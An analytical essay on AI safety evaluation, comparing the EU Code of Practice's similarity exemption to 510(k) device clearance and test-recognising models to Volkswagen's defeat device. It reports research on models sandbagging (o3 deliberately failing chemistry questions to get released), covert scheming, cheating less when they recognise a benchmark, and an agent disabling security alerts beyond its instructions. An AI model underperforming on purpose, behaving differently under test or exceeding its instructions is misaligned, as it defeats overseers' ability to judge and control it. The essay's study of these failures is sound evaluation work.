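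| Harmful answers from the worse model | Chance that it gives 520 clean answers | Chance that the better model does | Odds for the better model multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 13.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 1.003 |

Comparing the worse model with a perfectly safe one gives similar results. The odds then multiply by about 186 in the first row but by only 1.005 in the last.

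An evaluator needs 458 clean answers to multiply the odds by ten if the worse model's rate is one in 100, but 460,514 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical limit and concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms. That limit is an assumption. A computer can easily send half a million prompts, but writing that many genuinely different ones and grading the answers reliably is much harder.

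Similar prompts make a test less informative because a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. If prompts come in groups of ten, with even a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur cites Anthropic's published data on Claude 2, where evaluators collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported problems with four prompts. From these data, a reader can estimate the share of prompts that cause problems, but not the share of answers users receive that have problems.

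A more serious problem is that the test prompts may not resemble those the model will receive. Kaur compared two public collections of prompts with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the collections resembled each other much more than they resembled the users' questions. Most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so this difference alone does not discredit the collections. A proper check would require a large sample of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

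Better attacks can reveal more about a model's safety than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts who adapt their questions to the model's answers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is safe multiply by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that if the worse model's rate were one in 1,000. These percentages are invented, and Kaur argues that developers should measure the real ones. They could test the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability and publish how often the attack succeeds. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Without it, nobody can tell whether an attack failed because the model was safe or because the attack was weak. Developers also need to measure how often the attack breaks acceptably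 safe models, because an attack that breaks nearly every model cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

### Refusals and longer conversations

Counting harmful answers also requires a definition of harm, and many tests record only whether the model refuses. Anthropic objected to this in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), which defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how readily a model causes or contributes to harm, rather than what it can do. The company admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

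Scoring a model by its refusal rate can reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly but leave a person in crisis without support. Many questions in biology and cybersecurity have legitimate uses, and a suitable answer helps with those while withholding details that would enable an attack. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic therefore recommends measuring two errors: complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

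Anthropic also objects to tests that consist of a single prompt. People often obtain harmful information step by step, so a model that handles the first message well may provide such information by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target.

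To test this, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and react to the answers. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. This is closer to real use, but large samples require many more messages. By Kaur's reasoning, each conversation counts as one trial, so 520 conversations of ten messages require 5,200 messages and still give a bound no tighter than 0.57%. The result also depends on the model that plays the user. If it gives up easily or never produces a good excuse, the tested model can pass without facing a serious attempt.

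Developers often use another AI model to grade the answers, which can also hide failures. Anthropic cautions that such a grader may accept an answer containing harmful information because it also includes a warning. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, a clean result on 520 prompts only shows that the true rate is below about 1.1%, twice the bound for a perfect grader. Anthropic recommends comparing these graders with human experts, which would also give developers the miss rate they need to correct the bound.

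## Approval by similarity: hip implants and new versions of AI models

Testing an AI model thoroughly takes weeks, and developers often release several versions a year. They can avoid repeating much of this work if the results for one version also hold for the next. United States law has let medical device manufacturers reduce testing in a similar way since 1976.

The procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new questions about safety and the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then clears the device, usually without a clinical trial. This is a reduced assessment with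 the older device as the reference product. High-risk devices are supposed to go through full approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

In an artificial hip, a ball fixed to the thigh bone turns inside a cup in the pelvis. In DePuy's ASR XL, both parts were metal. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's reference products, then the reference products of those devices, and so on. The search went back more than five decades and covered 95 devices, including 52 different cup components.

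The FDA's review of the ASR XL focused on three features: a porous surface for bone to grow into, the metal-on-metal joint, and a ball 57 to 63 mm across, larger than in the total hip replacements used for comparison. No earlier device had combined all three. The review compared features with those of older devices, so it could miss a danger that came from combining them, as happened with the cladding tested in 2017. Ardaugh and colleagues also point out that many of the older devices used in such comparisons have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. Some are no longer used because patients did badly with them.

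DePuy recalled the ASR XL in August 2010. The registry of hip operations in England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed the implant replaced within five years. British guidance at the time accepted a replacement rate of 10% after ten years. As the metal surfaces rubbed together, they shed particles that could damage the surrounding bone and muscle.

Small differences can add up along a chain of comparisons even if every comparison is honest. Suppose a regulator would notice a device that failed 20% more often than its reference product, but not one that failed 15% more often. If the first device fails in 3% of patients and each of ten successors is 15% worse than the one before, the last device fails in

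3% × 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 12%

of patients. These numbers are invented. The real ancestry had many branches, and the new combination of features may have mattered more than gradual drift.

In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In February 2016 the agency required full approval for total hip replacements of this kind. Since 1976 Congress had wanted high-risk devices to go through full approval, but it let existing types and their successors use 510(k) until the FDA issued an order for each type, and the order for these hips took 40 years.

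### The case for clearing devices by similarity

The best argument for 510(k) is that most new devices differ little from older ones that doctors have used for years. If a manufacturer changes the handle of a surgical tool, the old tool's record is probably better evidence of the new tool's safety than a small trial would be.

Full trials also delay improvements. If an ordinary hip implant fails in 3% of patients within five years and a new one fails in 13%, a trial with about 110 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial is small, but it takes more than five years, and by then the manufacturer may have switched to another design.

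Approval by similarity depends on a reference product with a good record and a new device that resembles it as a whole. The ASR XL did not resemble its reference product as a whole, and 510(k) clearance did not guarantee that a reference product had a good record. Full approval does not completely solve the problem either. Redberg said that it does not always involve randomised trials, and she wanted high-risk devices to have both full approval and randomised trials (UCSF, 2013). A compromise would be to clear a new hip implant for a limited number of patients and follow them in a registry, much as the EU capped the number of driverless vehicles.

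### Europe's rule for similar AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to explain how to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter always requires developers who sign it to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

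Before selling a model, the developer must complete a full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Appendix 2 of the Code relaxes some duties for a model that resembles a "safe reference model". To serve as a reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code appeared, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
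- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, it scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
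- No known difference between the models, for instance in their tools or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other grounds to expect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference.

The first test resembles the American requirement that a new device raise no new safety questions. The second has no counterpart in the clearance of the ASR XL. A larger implant ball is not obviously safer or more dangerous than a smaller one, whereas a model's higher score on hacking tasks is a warning sign. The third test compares the whole model, together with the tools it can use. Comparing whole systems would have been useful on the 737 MAX, where an unchanged sensor became dangerous once new software depended on it.

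### What a similar model can skip

The most important exemption concerns outside scrutiny.

| Duty under the Code | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Qualified independent evaluators test the model before release | Waived for that risk |
| After release, independent evaluators get free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards | Waived for that risk |
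| The developer sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| The developer publishes a summary of the report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Waived |

The developer still has to run its own evaluations, report serious incidents, and justify its use of the exemption in its report to the AI Office. It must also update the report if the case for the model's safety weakens. A developer may also proceed without outside evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it has to take the extra uncertainty into account.

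These exemptions are much narrower than the 510(k) route, because the developer must still assess the new model itself. But they remove the people most likely to notice that the developer has misjudged the similarity. A model that qualifies also needs no published summary, so developers could be using the exemption without the public knowing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists similarly safe status as a reason not to update a report. No developer appears to have announced using the exemption for a particular model.

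If the reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers that it has a dangerous ability, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. This improves on the American system, where a new device can remain on sale after its reference product has left the market. Six months is still a long time for a model with millions of users. The general duty to update the report should often apply sooner, since a problem with the reference model weakens the case for every model that depends on it.

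### Models A, B and C

Suppose a developer puts model A through the full assessment, including outside evaluation. Model A solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer treats gains of up to two percentage points as too small to matter. Model B solves 52%, so the developer compares it with A and skips outside evaluation. Model C solves 54%, which is two points more than B but four points more than A, the model that had outside evaluation.

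| Model | Score | Compared with the model before it | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | full assessment | full assessment |
| B | 52% | 2 points higher, passes | 2 points higher, passes |
| C | 54% | 2 points higher, passes | 4 points higher, fails |

If B can serve as the reference for C, the chain can continue, and the tenth model after A could solve 70% of the tasks even though no outside evaluator has tested a model since A. If B cannot serve as the reference, the developer must compare C with A, and C fails that comparison.

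The Code does not settle this explicitly. A reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A developer could argue that B did so, since the rules did not require outside evaluation. But when a model loses its status as a reference, the developer must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that B had not completed that process before. The Code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk.

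The stricter reading is therefore more convincing, and it would prevent a chain of approvals like the hip implant's. Model B could become a reference later, but only after outside evaluators had tested it. A claim that model C is safe because it resembles B would then rest on evidence about B itself. The AI Office could settle which reading applies with one sentence of guidance.

The stricter reading still leaves one gap, and the hip case is a reason to watch it. A model qualifies separately for each risk, so a developer could compare its hacking ability with one reference and its ability to escape human control with another. This combination of abilities might be new, and a model that is better at hacking may also be harder to contain. A careful developer should catch this, because the tests require developers to consider relevant differences for each risk.

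### Models sold before the Code

A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without the full assessment or a report to the AI Office. The 1976 law treated medical devices already on sale in much the same way. This eases the transition, but some comparisons then start from a product nobody had to assess under the new rules.

The exception matters less for AI than it did for hip implants, because new models quickly become more capable than old ones. In early 2025, for instance, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, so a model that solves most of them could not pass the benchmark test against a reference model from that time. The exception will mostly help smaller, cheaper models whose abilities match those of an older flagship model.

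Some of those older models were risky enough to need safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. A new model with the same knowledge of biology and weaker safeguards should fail the third test, even if its benchmark scores are no higher. However, the developer decides whether the safeguards are weaker, without an outside evaluator.

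### How much a short benchmark can show

A benchmark score is an estimate, and a short benchmark gives a rough one. Suppose A and B are equally capable and each has an even chance on each of 200 independent questions. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

√(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05

or five percentage points. Seeing B score the same as A therefore does not show that B is no more capable. To show that with 95% confidence, B would have to score about eight points lower. A model exactly as capable as A would do so only one time in twenty.

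The Code's requirement for a wide safety margin supports such a strict comparison, but its allowance for equal scores and small gains supports a looser one. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by using more questions or by comparing the models question by question. If the uncertainty remains large, the exemption is useful mainly for models that are clearly weaker than the reference, and it is probably safest for those models.

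Benchmarks can also become too easy. If A and B both score 98%, B passes the test even if it is far better at problems the benchmark does not contain. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, so a developer ought to replace one on which both models score near 100%, but it then has to run the reference model on the new benchmark too.

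### Fixed and moving baselines

Comparisons also affect how developers set their own limits. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models.

The reasoning has some merit, because a second model that gives dangerous help may add little harm if anyone can already use a similar one. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But if each company may go slightly beyond the riskiest model on the market, the baseline rises with every release. This is the same drift as in the chain from A to C, except that several companies contribute to it.

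A fixed baseline avoids that. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its threshold for biological and chemical weapons on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model released in 2026 has to meet the same standard as one released in 2025, regardless of what competitors have sold in between. But the internet of 2021 is hard to recreate for a control group, so evaluators have to estimate what novices could have done with it.

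### When developers test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. These policies have to specify how much a model can change before earlier test results no longer apply.

OpenAI's framework calls for automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and for periodic "deep dives" to check that the automated results are valid. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the deep dives include work by human experts. Under its governance framework, the company may run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. The results help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated report.

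This arrangement resembles the use of computer codes and experiments in reactor safety, and it has the same weakness. A deep dive shows that the automated tests worked for one model, but if the next model solves problems in a different way, those tests may miss what it can do until the next deep dive. OpenAI reduces this risk by treating the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

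Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, an earlier version from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Suppose each release has 50% more effective compute than the one before. After three releases the total increase is 3.4-fold, and the fourth brings it to 5.1-fold, which triggers an assessment. If each release were compared only with the one before, the increase would always be 1.5-fold and would never reach the fourfold threshold.

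Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced that version in February 2026 and relies on published risk reports. Google DeepMind now also relies more on judgement. In 2024 it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, calls for another assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

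A developer's judgement can catch changes that a fixed multiple of training compute would miss, such as a new tool that makes a model more dangerous without any extra training. But outsiders can check a fixed multiple more easily than a developer's view of what is "material". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests using both. Its hypothetical developer runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access. It repeats the full assessment before a release, after any material change, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

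OpenAI's own rules may change again, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### The dispute over checkpoints

A developer can also test too early. During training, it saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and may test one while training continues. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Critics also objected that OpenAI often tested checkpoints instead of the models it released.

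OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models. The efficiency claim is reasonable for tests that a computer can grade, but automation does little to shorten a laboratory trial with novices. The similarity claim is an argument for a reduced assessment, with the checkpoint as the reference product, and it needs its own evidence.

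OpenAI used that reasoning in the December 2024 system card for its o1 model. The company had tested a near-final checkpoint for dangerous capabilities. It judged that the results still applied to the released model because later training had made only small improvements, such as in following instructions and formats.

Such improvements can matter more than they seem to. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, with one try at each, it completes the whole attack with probability

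0.95³² ≈ 19%

If better instruction-following raises the success rate per step to 97%, the probability is

0.97³² ≈ 38%

In this example, a two-point gain at each step almost doubles the chance of a complete attack, yet a short test of single steps could easily miss it. The real effect may be smaller, because the example assumes that the gain is the same at every step and that the model cannot recover from mistakes.

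The European Code now addresses both complaints. It gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most model evaluations. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the case for its safety, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. But the developer need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate", so it can rely on tests of a checkpoint if it can show that the final training made no important difference. Running the same automated tests on both versions would be an easy first step, and including some long tasks would make small gains easier to see.

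OpenAI's testing looked different by 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranked the company first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), citing the company's broader set of evaluations and its work with a range of outside testers. The ranking compares developers with each other, so it does not show that any of them tests enough.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the value of taking more time. An early assessment concluded that Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, and after further evaluations the company decided that it did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company also said that it was holding back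 models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. At each review, the company can check whether the version going forward is the one it tested.

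## Tests that can be recognised: diesel cars and AI models

A developer can test exactly the version it releases and still get a misleading result if that version behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars' software to turn the full emission controls on only during official tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

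### How the software detected the test

To certify a car's emissions, a laboratory puts it on rollers and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Using the same pattern every time makes cars comparable, but manufacturers know it in advance. Volkswagen's software used signals to detect the test that included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to an EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On rollers, a car can reach high speeds without anyone turning the steering wheel.

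A small road study exposed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. The award was about $69,000, according to slides from the university's research centre, CAFEE (2019). Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported results from several kinds of route in California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that the team also drove one car nearly 4,000 km and tested two of the three in a laboratory of California's air regulator.

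The multiples for the two Volkswagens below come from WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), and the names of the car models come from UBC Wiki. The emissions limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In grams per km |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.65 to 1.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.22 to 0.86 |
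| BMW X5 | mostly within the limit, except on a hilly rural route | mostly below 0.043 |

Three cars are too few to estimate how many models had the problem. But instrument error could not explain such large excesses, and the BMW showed that a diesel could stay near the limit on the road.

EPA formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, 16 months after the study. A week later, it told all manufacturers that it was adding checks for "defeat devices", the legal term for such software (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). These checks work best if manufacturers cannot predict them.

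### Cars tuned to the test

A car without test-detecting software can also do well in the laboratory and badly elsewhere, because engineers can tune it for the test conditions. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* reports tests of European diesels, run between 2012 and 2015 on the official laboratory cycle and on a more realistic one. The Euro 6 limit for NOx was 0.08 grams per kilometre.

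| Method of reducing nitrogen oxides | Cars | Official cycle (g/km) | More realistic cycle (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recirculating exhaust gas only | 8 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Trap in the exhaust | 40 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Catalyst with urea injection | 25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Average emissions across all 73 cars rose from about 0.05 to 0.18 grams, more than twice the limit. Five cars with traps emitted seven to 15 times the limit on the more realistic cycle.

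These measurements alone cannot show which cars detected the official test and which were only tuned for it. An inspector who searches a car's software for a defeat device may miss the tuning, but a broader test can reveal both.

### Europe's road test and its conformity factors

The European Commission was already preparing an on-road test before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of the European data came from members of the Commission's working group. From 2017, a new type of car also had to pass a 90- to 120-minute drive on town, country and motorway roads, with portable instruments attached, before it could be approved.

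The cars did not have to meet the laboratory limit on the road. Regulators multiplied it by a "conformity factor":

permitted road emissions = conformity factor × laboratory limit

| New types of car from | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 0.168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 0.114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 0.088 |

The Commission justified the factors by saying that portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones and that manufacturers needed time to adapt. Instrument error can justify a small allowance, but hardly one that more than doubles the limit. The factors also loosened the limit to protect manufacturers, unlike a safety margin, which usually makes a limit stricter to protect the public.

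Paris, Brussels and Madrid argued that the Commission had no power to relax the limit, and the EU's General Court agreed in December 2018. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in January 2022 because the cities were not entitled to sue, so it did not decide whether the Commission had that power.

Roadside instruments in European cities later measured much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones. The road test was probably the main reason for the drop, although regulators were also examining diesel software more closely by then.

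The new test did not affect cars already on the road. In a later analysis of diesels built before 2017, ICCT found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading suggests, but does not prove, that a car has a defeat device.

### Why an AI model may recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can arise without an engineer writing detection software, because models learn from vast amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and many tests contain clues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions clues such as synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour.

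Training may also encourage models to think about tests. Developers reward a model when its work scores well, so a model can get more reward by working out how its work will be graded. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during ordinary training for capability.

Recognition makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one test out of 500. Its chance of passing 520 tests, the size of the collection that Kaur examined, rises from 0.5% to

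0.998⁵²⁰ ≈ 35%

A model that recognised every test would always pass, however many tests the evaluators ran.

### The experiment of September 2025

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran into this problem in 2025. They were studying covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

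After the training, models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. In o3, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, according to Longterm Wiki. The researchers then edited the reasoning to find out whether these mentions affected the models' behaviour. Covert actions increased when the mentions were removed and decreased when more were added, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

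Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. The experiment does not show how much of it would remain in real use, and OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being tested may have distorted the results.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without saying so, or mention the test but behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act on that recognition vary independently.

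There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models do much better than chance when researchers ask them whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell the difference, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). However, a model that answers correctly when asked may not have considered the question while doing the original task.

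Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained on six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from real use, the best probe for each model ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time. The probes may partly respond to differences in style between the two sets of prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that the models represent the idea of a test.

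It is easier to count how often models say they are being tested than how often they know it, but the first is a poor guide to the second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Claude Opus 4.6 said so less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic noted in its system card, a report on the model, that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so (quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). A falling rate can therefore mean that models still notice tests but mention them less.

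In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, expressed suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's system card also reported a measure based on the model's internal activity. A second model judged, for each transcript of an automated audit, whether recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results:

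| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This comes closer to measuring whether a model acts on what it recognises. But as cheema points out, the percentages do not show whether the model behaved better or worse, or by how much.

### Better or worse behaviour in tests

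Experiments that change what a model believes give better evidence about its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then told them in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. Still, a difference this large would make the newer model look much safer in any test it recognised.

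A model can behave better in tests it recognises without intending to deceive anyone. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to suspicion in Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved more in some cases, but remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. According to Transformer, Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Such tests can still give a poor estimate of the model's ordinary behaviour, just as a driver's speed near a police car is a poor guide to how fast they usually drive.

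Recognition can also make a model behave worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

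The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the input. A model that takes the warning for one of those instructions has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

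If models sometimes mistake real work for a test, they may take risks because they believe nothing is at stake. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose authors include UK government researchers, notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being in a test in the reasoning of models that anyone can download, and found at most small effects on the answers, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Together, these findings suggest that evaluators have to measure the effect of evaluation awareness for each model and each kind of test, because they cannot apply one standard correction.

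### Deliberate underperformance

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities counts as a pass, so a model can look safe by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In one scenario from the 2025 experiment, o3 read a document stating that models that did too well in chemistry would not be released, and then answered some questions wrongly on purpose. Because the researchers had planted this incentive, the result shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often it would do so without one.

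According to Business Standard, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 considers several reasons a model might deliberately underperform on tests. A person could instruct it to, or the model could do so by itself to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. In either case, evaluators would mistake unwillingness for inability, which would undermine the argument that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities.

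As a defence, evaluators can use the fine-tuning that Goemans and colleagues recommend for elicitation, which may recover an ability the model was withholding. It works less well when nobody has good examples to train the model on, as with attacks that go beyond what human experts can do. Evaluators can also look for odd patterns, such as wrong answers to easy questions but correct answers to harder ones, though a capable model could avoid producing them.

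### Making tests more realistic

The most obvious remedy is to remove the clues that let a model recognise a test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI found that models recognised tests far less often when the tests were built from real use. But OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep improving it.

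OpenAI also replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a different model continue from the same point. When the task involves tools, another AI model simulates their responses using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. This is more flexible than replaying recorded traffic to a self-driving car. But inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the replay, and a more capable model may try something that the record does little to help simulate.

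### Checking the model's internal state

If evaluators can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, they can compare its behaviour with and without that recognition. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one internal representation of testing moderately increased misbehaviour. The model then misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 ordinarily did and less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. Random changes to the model's internal activity had much smaller effects, so the increase was probably not just a side effect of interfering with the model.

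Hua and colleagues checked the method on a model with a known problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that they trained the model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity and found that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Kaur wants this kind of check for attacks on safeguards. However, a deliberately trained model may be easier to correct than one that learned to recognise tests in many ways, so the method could still fail on the latter.

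Outside evaluators can use the method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. Without that access, they may be of little help when a model recognises their tests, and one evaluator has declined to issue an assessment for that reason. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which will analyse models' internals.

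### Monitoring and searching for failures

Observing real use largely avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. OpenAI monitors its models while its own staff use them, so it can find some failures before a public release. In one case that a test designer might never have thought of, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

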